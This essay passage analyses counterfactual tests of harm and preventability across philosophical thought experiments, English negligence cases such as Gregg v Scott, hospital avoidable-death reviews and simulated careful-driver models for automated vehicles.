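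A larger group can contain several smallest groups that could have prevented the harm. Suppose a platform kills a hundred miners if two or more people stand on it, and three people do. Any two of them could have saved the miners by staying off, so there are three such pairs. Feit combines the pairs and says that all three people together harmed the miners. But Carlson and colleagues show that combining harms in this way can lead to a contradiction. In their example, a man with a headache takes two painkillers, which cure it but give him heartburn. One pill would have cured the headache without the heartburn. Each pill therefore harmed him, given that he took the other, and Feit's rule combines the two harms into a joint one. Yet he would have been even worse off with no pills, so by the matching rule for benefits, the two pills together also benefited him overall. It seems safer to say only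 that each of the three pairs on the platform harmed the miners.

Feit continued to defend the approach, and in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022) he used it to answer another objection to the counterfactual comparative account. Parfit abandoned it, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that he had been mistaken and that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what people do together. He was writing about what makes acts right, however, so one can agree with him and still think that the two shots harmed Z. Petersson also separates harm from wrongdoing. He denies that anyone harmed Z but allows that both shooters acted wrongly and share responsibility for the death, because responsibility requires causal involvement, not a difference to the result.

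### Leaving out the other shot

It is hard to tell Z's family that the two shots killed him but neither gunman harmed him. A second response is to judge each man as if the other had never fired. X's shot then makes the difference between 1 and 0, so X harmed Z by 1, and so did Y. The two amounts add up to twice what Z lost, but they overlap, as the harms from the disease and the poor surgical technique did.

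Jedenheim Edling uses a test of this kind to decide who belongs to a harmful group. He needs it for a case from Alastair Norcross, in which X tricks a man into drinking poison. The man goes to a soda machine to get rid of the taste, and Y, who is waiting there for a victim, shoots him dead. Without the poison, the man would never have met Y, so the smallest group whose absence would have saved him contains only X, and Feit's rule leaves Y out. Jedenheim Edling asks instead what would have happened if Y had fired and X had not used the poison. The man would still have died, which is enough to include Y in the group.

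If the test is applied directly to individuals, it can count people as having harmed a victim they did nothing to. Carlson and colleagues describe a late shooter who fires into Z's body after X has killed Z. Without X's shot, the late shooter's bullet would have killed Z, so by this test the late shooter harmed a man who was already dead. They raise the case as an objection to plural harm, because Feit's and Jedenheim Edling's accounts both include the late shot in the pair of shots that together harm Z.

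The test can avoid this by applying only to acts that are part of a cause of the death. Suppose the model has a separate variable for whether the late bullet kills Z. It didn't, and if we hold that fixed and remove X's shot, Z lives. X's shot is then a complete cause by itself, so AC3 excludes the late shot. When the bullets arrive together, neither shot is a complete cause by itself, so AC3 excludes neither and the test applies to both men.

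### Assuming that the other man would have held his fire

The third response reaches its verdict by varying the context. X's situation includes what Y does, and the check may consider a context in which Y doesn't shoot. Z then dies if X shoots and lives if X doesn't. The check may vary the context because, in the actual one, X's not shooting would have been no worse for Z, who would have died either way. The comparison is the same as when we left out Y's shot, but the claim is stronger because it requires an argument that it was reasonable to assume Y wouldn't shoot. If that assumption was reasonable, X harmed Z; otherwise X didn't, and we can say at most that X and Y harmed Z together.

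A ranking by normality can misidentify who did the harm, even though it seems to supply the argument because murder is both rare and illegal. Suppose that Y is a police marksman with a duty to shoot Z, and X is a murderer who happens to fire at the same moment. If the check is based on people doing what they should, it may remove the murderer's shot but not the marksman's. The result would be that the marksman harmed Z and the murderer did not.

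A defender could run the check on the assumption that the other person holds back whenever he was able to, whatever his duty was. Both men then harmed Z, and the marksman can answer that he was right to do so. This is a better result, but it makes the third response equivalent to the second whenever both people could have held back. The assumption about other people is more useful when an agent needed their help to prevent a harm.

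### The Joker and the Riddler

The Joker used the last of his tear gas on one of Batman's eyes, and the Riddler decided to spare the other eye. Let J be 1 if the Joker sprays and 0 otherwise, and let R be the same for the Riddler. The number of eyes with gas in them is then O = J + R. In fact J = 1 and R = 0, so O = 1.

Beckers and colleagues hold fixed that the Riddler did not spray (R = 0). Changing J to 0 then makes O = 0, so the Joker's spraying caused Batman to have one sprayed eye rather than none. With the utilities from the first tear gas case, the Joker harmed him by 0.3.

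In the paper's version of the story, the Riddler would have left Batman alone if the Joker had, so the Joker could have kept both eyes clear without anyone's cooperation. If we change the story so that the Riddler would have sprayed one eye himself if the Joker had not, we need to hold R fixed. The Riddler's equation becomes R = 1 − J, so changing J to 0 makes R = 1, and Batman still has one sprayed eye. As with X and Y, Batman would have been unharmed only if both men had held back, but here we can keep R at 0 because that is its actual value. The Joker again harmed Batman, and the harm is strict because Batman would have been no better or worse off if the Joker had not sprayed him. If the Riddler would have sprayed both eyes, H3 fails and the harm is not strict.

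So under AC2, another person's restraint can help establish an agent's guilt only if that person actually held back. That is a strange basis for distinguishing the Joker from X. The Joker's guilt is easier to establish because the Riddler chose to leave Batman alone, and X's is harder to establish because Y chose to shoot, even though X did something far worse.

### The officer's part

The officer with one loyal soldier and one spy also depends on what two other people do. Let G be 1 if he orders them to shoot, L be 1 if the loyal soldier fires and S be 1 if the spy fires:

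- L = G
- S = 1 − G
- D = max(L, S)

The officer's silence counted as a cause of the death when we held fixed that the loyal soldier did not shoot. If the officer gives the order instead, changing G to 0 while holding fixed that the spy does not shoot gives D = 0, so the order is a cause too. If we exchange the soldiers' labels and swap "order" with "no order", the equations are unchanged, so no definition that uses only the equations can treat the officer differently in the two situations.

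Most people do treat him differently, and joint feasibility may explain why. The man lives only if neither soldier fires. That could happen if the officer said nothing and both men did as he wished, or if he gave the order and both disobeyed it. An officer can normally count on obedience, so he had reason to aim at the first combination, in which his part was to say nothing. If he says nothing, he has done his part and it is the spy who has wrecked the plan, whereas by giving the order he abandons the plan himself. The same reasoning counts against X and Y, since Z could have been saved only if both held their fire, and neither did.

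This explanation would fail if the officer knew about the spy, because he could not then expect obedience. But if he also knew which soldier was the spy, he could have saved the man without relying on loyalty, by ordering only the spy to shoot. The spy would have refused, and the loyal soldier, with no order, would not have fired. Leaving that option off the list is fair only because the officer, like the nurse at the locked cabinet, did not know what he needed to know.

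### When to count on other people

An agreement between the people involved can remove the problem altogether, so conspirators have a weaker defence than strangers who happen to fire together. Petersson points out that when two accomplices commit a murder, it is often reasonable to think that neither would have acted without the other. If X and Y murder Z, and Y would have gone home had X backed out, then X could have saved Z alone, and by an ordinary check X harmed Z. If the probability that Y would have gone home is 0.6, backing out still passes the 50 percent standard.

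Suppose A and B have agreed to crew a lifeboat that needs two people. Both stay at home while on duty, and a swimmer drowns. Each can truthfully say that going to the boat alone would have achieved nothing. But A didn't know that B was staying at home, and if B had turned out for nine of the last ten calls, A passed up what looked like a 90 percent chance of launching the boat. When judging each of them, it seems reasonable to assume that the other would have cooperated.

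It would be less reasonable if B had phoned to say that she refused to come. The rescue would still have been jointly feasible, since she was able to come, but A could no longer count on her. If she had phoned to say that she was in hospital and couldn't come, the rescue would not have been feasible even jointly. In both cases, the check should then cover what A could have done after the call, such as phoning another volunteer.

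Even without an agreement, people may have been able to coordinate by communicating. Two strangers on the beach have no duty roster, but if one could have called the other over, calling was an action available to one person, and we can ask how likely it was to bring help. Nobody on the platform could have saved the miners by stepping off alone, but any of the three could have told the others what was about to happen. The shooters could not have communicated if neither knew the other was there.

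Avoiding harm together becomes less realistic as the group grows. In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) argues that individuals have two kinds of duty in response to social problems caused by many uncoordinated actions, one of which is to collectivize. A person with this duty can't excuse herself just by saying that her own restraint would have changed nothing, because she might also have helped to organize other people. But if that effort was unlikely to succeed, it would be wrong to judge her as though everyone else had agreed to join.

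## How courts and hospital reviews decide what could have been prevented

Judges run a feasibility check in almost every negligence case, which they call proof of causation. Someone who sues a doctor must prove that the doctor failed to take reasonable care, which lawyers call a *breach of duty*, and that the patient would have done better without the breach. A doctor who plainly failed to take care can still win if the failure made no difference to the patient.

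### The night-watchman's tea

That happened in *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, a 1968 English case. At about 5 am on 1 January 1966, three night-watchmen drank tea that contained arsenic and soon began to vomit. They arrived at the hospital's emergency department at about 8 am, according to *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (Wiss-Carline, 2026). A nurse telephoned the doctor on duty, who was ill himself, and he told the men to go home and call their own doctors. One of them, Mr Barnett, died at about 1:30 pm, and his widow sued.

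The judge found that the hospital owed the men a duty of care because its emergency department was open. It would probably have owed them none if it had closed and announced that it could take no patients. The doctor breached that duty by not examining them. The judge then considered what would have happened if the doctor had examined them. Mr Barnett would not have been in a bed until about 11 a.m., and the staff would then have needed time to find out what was wrong with him. The expert evidence was that they had no reasonable prospect of giving him the antidote before he died, so his widow lost her case even though she had proved negligence.

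If the default is for Mr Barnett to be alive, neither sending him home nor admitting him would have achieved that outcome. The poison harmed him, as the disease harmed the surgical patient, and the doctor's refusal did not cause his death. One expert accepted that treatment might have delayed his death somewhat. A few more hours of life would have been an improvement, but the claim was for his death, so the argument in court was about whether he could have survived.

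### Putting reasonable care in place of the breach

Lord Nicholls describes the usual method in the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a case about a late cancer diagnosis. Claimants prove their present position and the position they would have been in without the wrongful act. A judge works out the second by replacing the wrongful act with reasonable care and changing as little else as possible, much as an intervention changes one variable in a causal model. In Mr Barnett's case, the judge kept the arsenic, the time he arrived and the speed of the hospital's tests unchanged.

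To decide whether harm could have been avoided, courts replace the care the patient received with reasonable care, which is a modest standard. A lucky doctor might have guessed at arsenic straight away and sent for the antidote, but the judge did not use that doctor as the comparison. Similarly, the nurse at the locked cabinet could have entered the right code only by luck. Claimants can complain only that they missed the care they were owed, even if someone could have given better care.

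Deciding what people would have done next is harder. In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol & Co*, a 1962 case, a steel erector fell to his death after his employer had failed to provide safety belts. His widow lost her claim because the evidence indicated that he would probably not have worn one. The judges imagined the employer providing belts but assumed the man's habits would have stayed the same.

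Courts are more careful about the habits of the person in breach. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords considered the case of Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old whose breathing failed in hospital. His heart stopped, and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. A doctor had negligently failed to come when a nurse called her. Only a tube in his windpipe would have saved him, and the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come.

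The doctor's defence resembles Professor Procrastinate's. An actualist would accept it, because she would not have used the tube and so coming would have made no difference. But the judges also asked whether coming and not using the tube would have been negligent. If so, the defence would have failed, because a second breach would have excused the first. The experts disagreed about the tube, and the judges accepted that a competent doctor might have decided against it, so the claim failed. The rule is therefore actualist unless the choice the doctor would have made was negligent, in which case it is possibilist.

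When the outcome depended on a third party, judges sometimes award damages for the lost chance instead of deciding what would have happened. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman missed an interview for a beauty competition because nobody notified her properly. She received damages for her lost chance of being one of the winners, although nobody could say whether the competition's judges would have picked her. In *Gregg v Scott*, Lord Hoffmann conceded that the difference between *Chaplin* and the steel erector's case looks arbitrary, and he attributed it to policy.

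### More likely than not

English civil courts decide past facts on the *balance of probabilities*, which means a judge treats anything more likely than not as certain. They generally apply the same rule to what would have happened without a breach of duty. A claimant who lost a leg gets full damages for the leg if he shows a 51 percent probability that proper care would have saved it, but nothing for it at 49 percent.

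Stephen Hotson was 13 when he fell about 12 feet from a tree in 1977 and injured his hip. The hospital missed the injury for five days. The joint lost its blood supply and became permanently deformed. According to CaseMine's *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, the trial judge found a 75 percent probability that this would have happened even with prompt treatment. He valued the disability at £46,000 and awarded 25 percent of that, £11,500, for the lost chance of avoiding it, plus £150 for five days of pain. The House of Lords set aside the £11,500 in 1987.

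*McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009) describes the delay as turning a 75 percent risk into an inevitability. The House of Lords reasoned instead that, by the time the boy reached the hospital, either enough blood vessels had survived the fall to keep the joint alive or they had not. Probably they had not, so the hospital probably could not have saved the joint. On this view, the 25 percent chance reflected the doctors' uncertainty about his hip, and the hospital had not taken any chance away from him.

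Malcolm Gregg's case was less clear. In November 1994 he showed a lump under his arm to his doctor, Dr Scott, who told him it was harmless fatty tissue. It was a cancer of the lymph system, and the mistake delayed his treatment by about nine months. The experts counted survival for more than ten years as a cure. With prompt treatment, 42 percent of similar patients would have survived that long, but with the delay only 25 percent would. The trial judge therefore found that Mr Gregg would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment, and in 2005 the House of Lords upheld that decision by three votes to two.

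Lady Hale, who voted with the majority, compared Hotson's case to a coin that had landed before he reached the hospital. In other cases, she said, the doctor snatches the coin away while it is still in the air. Nobody could say how Mr Gregg's cancer would have responded to earlier treatment, even if they knew its condition when he first saw Dr Scott.

Lord Nicholls, who would have allowed the claim, thought the threshold close to arbitrary. He pointed out that a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60 to 40 percent can get compensation, but one whose chance falls from 40 percent to nothing cannot. His example is stronger than he suggests, because negligence can make the difference less often among the patients who can get compensation. Take 100 patients whose chance fell from 60 to 40 percent, and suppose that delay never helps anyone (an assumption that outcome statistics alone cannot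 establish). Of the 60 who fail to recover and could sue, 20 would have recovered with prompt treatment, which is one in three. Among 100 patients whose chance fell from 40 percent to nothing, all fail to recover, and 40 would have recovered with prompt treatment.

So patients in the group that gets nothing are more likely to have lost a recovery through the negligence. If judges consider only a patient's prospects when he first saw the doctor, the rule compensates the group less likely to have lost one. Since 40 percent of such patients recover even after a delay, a patient's failure to recover is some evidence that his illness was hard to treat.

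### Compensation for a lost chance

The alternative is to treat the chance itself as what the patient lost. Lady Hale gives the example of a leg worth £100,000 in damages. If negligence removes the whole chance of saving it, the two rules give these awards:

| Chance of saving the leg with proper care | Award under the threshold | Award for the lost chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £0 | £20,000 |
| 49% | £0 | £49,000 |
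| 51% | £100,000 | £51,000 |
| 90% | £100,000 | £90,000 |

Lord Nicholls argued that a doctor's duty is to improve a patient's prospects, whatever they are, and that the duty would be empty if a patient with a 45 percent chance of recovery had no remedy for losing it. English courts already compensate a client who loses the chance to sue because his solicitor missed a deadline, even if he might have lost the case anyway. Lord Nicholls thought it would be strange to value a chance of money more highly than a chance of life. He also thought it unfair to hold the uncertainty against the patient, since the doctor's negligence prevented anyone from finding out how prompt treatment would have gone. Some American courts had accepted such arguments long before, including the Supreme Court of Washington in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983).

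Paying for lost chances also makes defendants pay about the right total. If 100 patients each lose a 20 percent chance of keeping a leg, the negligence causes 20 of them to lose a leg. At £100,000 a leg, their losses total £2 million. Under the threshold, these patients get nothing, while 100 awards of £20,000 add up to £2 million. But none of the 100 gets the right amount. The 20 who would have kept the leg get a fifth of what they lost, and the other 80 are paid for a leg they would have lost anyway.

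Lord Hoffmann's main objection was that the progress of a disease has a definite cause, even if medicine cannot discover it. On his view, the delay either shortened Mr Gregg's life or did not, and the burden of proof exists to deal with not knowing which. This isn't a very persuasive reason to give the chance no value. A lottery ticket is still worth money after the draw if nobody has looked up the winning numbers, so a chance can have value even when the outcome is already fixed.

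Lady Hale's objection is stronger. Nearly every claim about a lost outcome could become a claim about a lost chance. If claimants could choose, those with good prospects would ask for the full amount and the rest would ask for a share, so defendants would almost always pay something. If everyone had to claim for a chance, most people who now win would get less. She also expected judges to find a reduced chance in almost every case, because the care a doctor left out was meant to improve the patient's chances.

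Her worry is easy to understand in terms of feasibility. Dr Scott probably could not have given Mr Gregg a cure, but he could certainly have given him a 42 percent chance of one by referring him to a hospital. The check is much easier to pass when the default is a chance of a cure instead of a cure. But a patient can then count as harmed and still recover completely. Mr Gregg was still alive when the judges ruled, more than ten years after he first showed Dr Scott the lump.

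He might have done better to claim for smaller losses than the loss of a cure. The trial judge had found that prompt treatment would probably have produced at least a temporary remission. Lady Hale thought that he could have recovered damages for any extra suffering the delay caused, or for having to undergo harsher treatment sooner. The delay may also have shortened the median survival of patients like him. But his lawyers had concentrated on a cure, so the trial did not examine these smaller losses. In effect, they had tried to pass the restoration test, when passing the improvement test would have been enough for a modest award.

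### A safer design

American product liability law includes a similar feasibility check. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers whose summaries of the law many courts follow, published the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 2(b), a product's design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and if the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant therefore has to propose a specific better design and defend it.

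The claimant must show that the manufacturer could practicably have adopted the alternative design when it sold the product, although that design need not have been on the market. Courts then weigh what the design would have done to the product's price, usefulness, durability and appearance against the danger it would have removed. The design must also be safer overall, so a guard that would have saved the claimant's finger does not count if it would have created equal or greater dangers for other users. Because this test considers all users, it differs from a judgment of harm, which concerns one person, and is closer to the hospital's defence of its policy for reading all scans.

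In *Osorio v. One World Technologies*, a federal appeals court in 2011 upheld a $1.5 million award to a man who had badly injured his hand on a cheap table saw. His case relied on a device that stops the blade when it touches flesh. The manufacturer argued that the device would have made a light, inexpensive saw much heavier and more expensive, but the court held that the jury could weigh this for itself. The dispute was more about how much a manufacturer should have to give up to make a safer saw than about whether one was physically possible.

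Critics say the requirement puts too heavy a burden on injured people, who must pay experts to design a safer version of the product. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected the requirement for that reason in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co.* (1997), when the rule was still a draft. It noted that claimants would need an expert even when jurors could see the defect for themselves. Defenders reply that almost anything can be made safer at some price, so nobody can judge whether a design is safe enough without comparing it with another. The Restatement also eases the burden by not requiring claimants to build a prototype, or to propose any alternative design if the product obviously malfunctioned.

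The reply works for saws and ladders, but less well for a product that is dangerous in every version. The Restatement's example is an exploding cigar. There may be no safer design that still explodes, but the manufacturer could have chosen not to sell the cigar. The Restatement allows that a court might find such a design defective, even without a safer alternative, if the product is very dangerous and has very little use. Without that exception, a check that considered only alternative designs would leave out the most obvious way to avoid the injury.

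### Reviews of hospital deaths

Courts see only the deaths that lead to lawsuits. To find out how many deaths better care would prevent, researchers ask doctors to read the records of patients who died. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 physicians review the records of 111 patients who had died at seven veterans' hospitals, producing 383 reviews. Among patients receiving active care, the reviewers rated almost 23 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care, but only 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable.

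A much larger English study produced a lower figure. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) randomly chose 100 deaths at each of 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run the country's public hospitals. The 67 reviewing doctors first looked for a problem in care that had contributed to the death, then judged how likely it was that the death was avoidable.

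| Judgment | Deaths out of 3,400 |
|---|---|
| Slight evidence that it was avoidable | 115 |
| Possibly avoidable, but less than 50–50 | 101 |
| Probably avoidable, more than 50–50 | 74 |
| Strong evidence that it was avoidable | 45 |
| Definitely avoidable | 4 |

Hogan and colleagues counted the last three groups, 123 deaths or 3.6 percent. This threshold, the same one an English judge uses, leaves out 216 deaths that better care had some chance of preventing. Leaving them out may matter less for a total than for a lawsuit. If the five judgments meant probabilities of 10, 35, 65, 85 and 100 percent (figures chosen only for illustration), the expected number of avoidable deaths would be about 137, not far from 123. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) compared a five-point scale with one from 0 to 100. The second scale would allow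 this calculation without guessing what probability each judgment stands for.

Some reviews of injury deaths have a middle category for cases that the courts would dismiss. *Preventable trauma deaths in the Western Cape of South Africa* describes a scheme that classes a death as preventable if the patient had more than a 50 percent chance of survival, and as potentially preventable if the chance was 25 to 50 percent. Mr Gregg's 42 percent chance would have put him in the middle category.

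Hospital reviews may also include the quality of care in their definition of a preventable death. *Preventable trauma deaths* gives three conditions: the injuries were survivable, the care fell below the standard, and the errors contributed to the death. By this definition, a death is not preventable if everyone followed a poor standard, even if a better one would have saved the patient. The definition is therefore a poor guide to whether the standard should change, though it is a fair way to judge the staff.

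### How far reviewers agree

Two competent doctors can read the same record and disagree about whether the patient could have lived. Hayward and Hofer reported a reliability of only 0.34 for two reviewers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hogan and colleagues had two doctors review each of 486 cases and got a kappa of 0.45, which they describe as moderate. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Hogan and colleagues also report that high reliability would take five or more reviewers for each record.

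The raw rate of agreement can be misleading because reviewers sometimes agree by chance. In *Consequences of the emergency response to COVID-19*, a review of deaths in one British city, reviewers agreed 79 percent of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.75 on one method and 0.27 on another. The higher figure assumes that chance would produce each of the six possible scores equally often, so that reviewers would agree by chance only one time in six. But the panel scored 80 percent of cases "definitely not avoidable", so two reviewers who guessed in those proportions would agree often. The lower figure corresponds to chance agreement of about 71 percent. It is the better guide here, because reviewers can easily agree that most deaths were unavoidable while still disagreeing about the few that might have been avoided.

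*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* shows how unreliable one reviewer's opinion can be. Four physicians reviewed each of 480 deaths, and a statistical analysis classed about one in 12 as possibly preventable with error-free care. Even for these deaths, each reviewer had a 50 percent probability of choosing the lowest rating for preventability. The reviewers could identify unpreventable deaths, but they could not say with much confidence which of the others were preventable.

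The wording of the question may also change the answer. In Hogan and colleagues' study, the rate of deaths judged avoidable was 5.2 percent in 2009 and 3.0 percent in 2012 and 2013. The 2009 form asked whether problems in care had caused the death or *contributed* to it. The later form asked whether the death could have been avoided if the problems had not occurred, which is a feasibility question. A missed infection can contribute to the death of a patient who would have died anyway. But the researchers list other possible reasons for the fall, including sicker patients, better care and a growing reluctance to criticise colleagues, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the wording.

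The same study compared avoidable deaths with the *standardised mortality ratio*, a simpler measure that involves no judgment about whether a death could have been prevented. It compares the number of deaths at a hospital with the number expected for patients like its own, and a ratio of 100 means the two are equal. When the ratio was 10 points higher, the share of deaths that were avoidable was only 0.3 percentage points higher, and the true difference could easily have been zero. A hospital can therefore have more deaths than expected without having more preventable ones. The link was weak partly because avoidable deaths are rare and both methods measure them poorly.

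In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) warned against a British government plan to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. Spread over the 141 acute trusts in England, that would be about 14 deaths each. If 3.6 percent of deaths were avoidable, the average trust would have one avoidable death in its sample every two years, so its rank would depend mostly on luck.

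### How long the patient would have lived

Hayward and Hofer also asked their reviewers how long the patients would have lived with optimal care. The reviewers estimated that 6 percent of those who died would have left the hospital alive. But after accounting for the patients' prognosis and correcting for disagreement between reviewers, the estimate was that only 0.5 percent would have lived for three months or more in good cognitive health. Some of the drop comes from the statistical correction, so we can't conclude that the rest of the 6 percent were all within three months of death.

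A critic writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) called it ethically indefensible to discount patients because they would soon have died anyway. He was right that a shortened life is a loss even if the patient had little time left. He also pointed out that the 6 percent was close to the 8 percent in the earlier Harvard Medical Practice Study, which many doctors had refused to believe.

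The smaller figure is also useful, because a health service that wants to know how much life better care would save needs both the number of patients and the time each would have gained. About 60 percent of the deaths in 2009 that Hogan's reviewers judged avoidable were of frail, elderly patients whom they expected to live for less than a year. Reporting deaths by the length of life lost would be more informative than choosing one period and counting anyone who would have lived for less than that as zero.

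Researchers do not always define preventability. *Preventability of Severe Maternal Morbidity*, a recent survey of research on dangerous complications of pregnancy and childbirth in rich countries, found that eight of 19 studies did not explicitly define it. Their rates of preventable harm are hard to compare, because one reviewer may judge a case against ordinary care at the same hospital while another judges it against care from a specialist at the bedside.

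By contrast, *Causes of Death Among Stillbirths and Children Aged <5 Years*, which covers deaths in seven countries in Africa and South Asia from 2016 to 2024, explains that its reviewers called a death preventable if a plausible change in health care, access to care or the family's response could have averted it. They based this judgment on the services, resources and policies available locally, and left out wider political and financial causes. The death of a newborn because no hospital in the district had a ventilator might therefore count as unpreventable, while the same death in a well-equipped city would count as preventable. This standard is fair to the nurses and doctors who had no ventilator, but a health minister who could have bought one should not treat the resulting figure as a measure of what was possible.

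## Whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision

Reviewers of hospital deaths disagree partly because each has to imagine what better care would have done. Vehicle regulators have tried to avoid this problem by defining a careful driver in numbers. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. They are meant for roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it in a simulation.

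### The simulated driver

An annex to the regulation offers two models of this driver as guidance. They cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. The simpler model, which *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) attributes to Japanese experts, gives the driver a fixed delay. In a cut-in, this *fixed-delay model* works as follows:

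- The driver ignores the other car's sideways movement until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since cars normally wander that much.
- The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- The driver brakes only if the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is under 2 seconds.
- The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², on a road with good grip.

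### A cut-in, step by step

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) and a car in the next lane at 72 km/h (20 m/s). The slower car starts to move into the automated car's lane at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. When its centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of its original lane, it is 22 metres ahead. The automated car is closing the gap at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 2.2 seconds.

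1. The simulated driver takes 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds to react. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres to 10.5, and the time to collision falls to 1.05 seconds, so the driver brakes.
2. While the braking builds up, the closing speed falls from 10 to 7.7 m/s, and the gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres to 5.0.
3. At full braking, the driver needs 7.7² / (2 × 7.6) = 3.9 metres to bring the closing speed to zero. The cars end up travelling at the same speed, about 1 metre apart.

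The driver avoids the collision, so it counts as preventable. But at the original closing speed, the cars would close the last metre in only a tenth of a second. If the driver took 0.9 seconds to start braking instead of 0.75, the gap would be 9 metres when braking began, and the automated car would hit the other at a closing speed of about 10 km/h. The same collision would then count as unpreventable. With the original delay, the smallest gap at which the driver avoids the collision is about 21 metres.

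This is a restoration test, so it doesn't account for how severe a collision is. In the version with the longer delay, braking reduces the closing speed at impact from 36 to 10 km/h. A system that didn't brake would therefore leave its passengers much worse off than a careful driver would, even though the collision was unavoidable. The regulation separately requires the system to minimize the risks to its occupants and other road users.

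### What the simulation holds fixed

The simulation changes only how the driver responds. In the worked example, the other car's speed and path stay the same, as do the road and the automated car's speed when the cut-in begins.

Holding the other car's path fixed ignores the possibility that its driver would notice the danger and swerve back. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, simulated what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over from the software. Where necessary, it also simulated other people's reactions, such as a following driver braking when the Waymo car slowed down. This is more realistic, but it adds assumptions about a second driver. For a cut-in, the fixed path seems the safer choice, since an automated car shouldn't rely on the other driver to correct the mistake.

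Holding the automated car's speed fixed is harder to justify. At 100 km/h instead of 108, the simulated driver would have needed a gap of only about 15 metres. A careful driver might well have slowed down beside a line of slower cars before any of them moved across. As with the waiter's tip, the answer depends on which decision one is checking. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticizes simulated tests for concentrating on collision avoidance and neglecting the rest of good driving. The UN regulation requires anticipatory behaviour, but the fixed-delay model starts only when the danger appears.

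Both of the regulation's models can only brake, so neither can represent the swerve that Bob says he would have made. A collision that counts as unpreventable under these models may therefore have been avoidable by steering.

### The models against real drivers

The regulation's other model uses *fuzzy logic*, which treats danger as a matter of degree. The simulated driver predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 4 m/s² for a developing danger and up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one.

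In the worked example, the fuzzy driver detects the danger as soon as the other car starts to move sideways, and brakes almost 0.8 seconds earlier than the fixed-delay driver. If the gap is 20 metres instead of 22, the fixed-delay driver crashes, but the fuzzy driver avoids the collision with about 2 metres to spare, even at 4 m/s². So whether this collision counts as preventable depends on which model is used.

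Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models against real drivers in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving over two years. In each one, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. Olleja and colleagues removed the volunteer's braking, kept the car at a constant speed from that point, and used each model to determine when the car would brake. The other car followed its original path.

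The fixed-delay driver reacted in 34 of the 38 cases. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds across all 34. It crashed three times, out of 24 cases where not reacting would have led to a crash. The fuzzy driver never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

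Leaving out crashes can't have made the human drivers look much better in the comparison, because only three of the 685 cut-ins the researchers started with were crashes. The volunteers were unusually young, and two-thirds of those in the 38 cases were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average drivers, or even worse ones, than to careful ones. A model of a *careful* driver should therefore have reacted earlier than most of the volunteers did.

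They trace the three crashes to the fixed delay. In each case the other car moved across quickly, but the simulated driver's delay was 1.15 seconds regardless of the car's sideways speed. The fuzzy driver can brake too readily. In the worked example, with a gap of 24 metres and cars of ordinary size, it would brake even if the other car drifted sideways at only 0.5 m/s, which might just be careless steering within its lane.

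These faults can lead to opposite errors in the feasibility check. The fixed-delay model can make an automated car's collision look unavoidable when an ordinary driver would have avoided it. The fuzzy model can make a collision look preventable because the simulated driver had already slowed down for a harmless drift that a careful human would have ignored. Olleja and colleagues also point out that the regulation gives no sources for the values in the fixed-delay model. The missing sources matter because a tenth of a second can change the result.

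### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo had already developed a model with a variable delay. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the company's software with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The model is based on the response times of people who were looking at the road when a conflict arose. It has the form

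response time = a + b × ramp-up time

where the ramp-up time is roughly how long the situation takes to become clearly dangerous. A sudden cut-in has a short ramp-up time, so the simulated driver responds to it sooner. This is the adjustment that the fixed-delay model lacks.

Changing *a* makes the simulated driver react faster or slower in every situation, similar to choosing a quicker or slower percentile of the population. Lowering *a* by a tenth of a second would reduce the gap needed in the worked example by 1 metre. Waymo sets *a* itself, based on the level of risk it considers acceptable. That is reasonable for internal testing, but anyone relying on the result in a dispute with Waymo would want someone else to check it.

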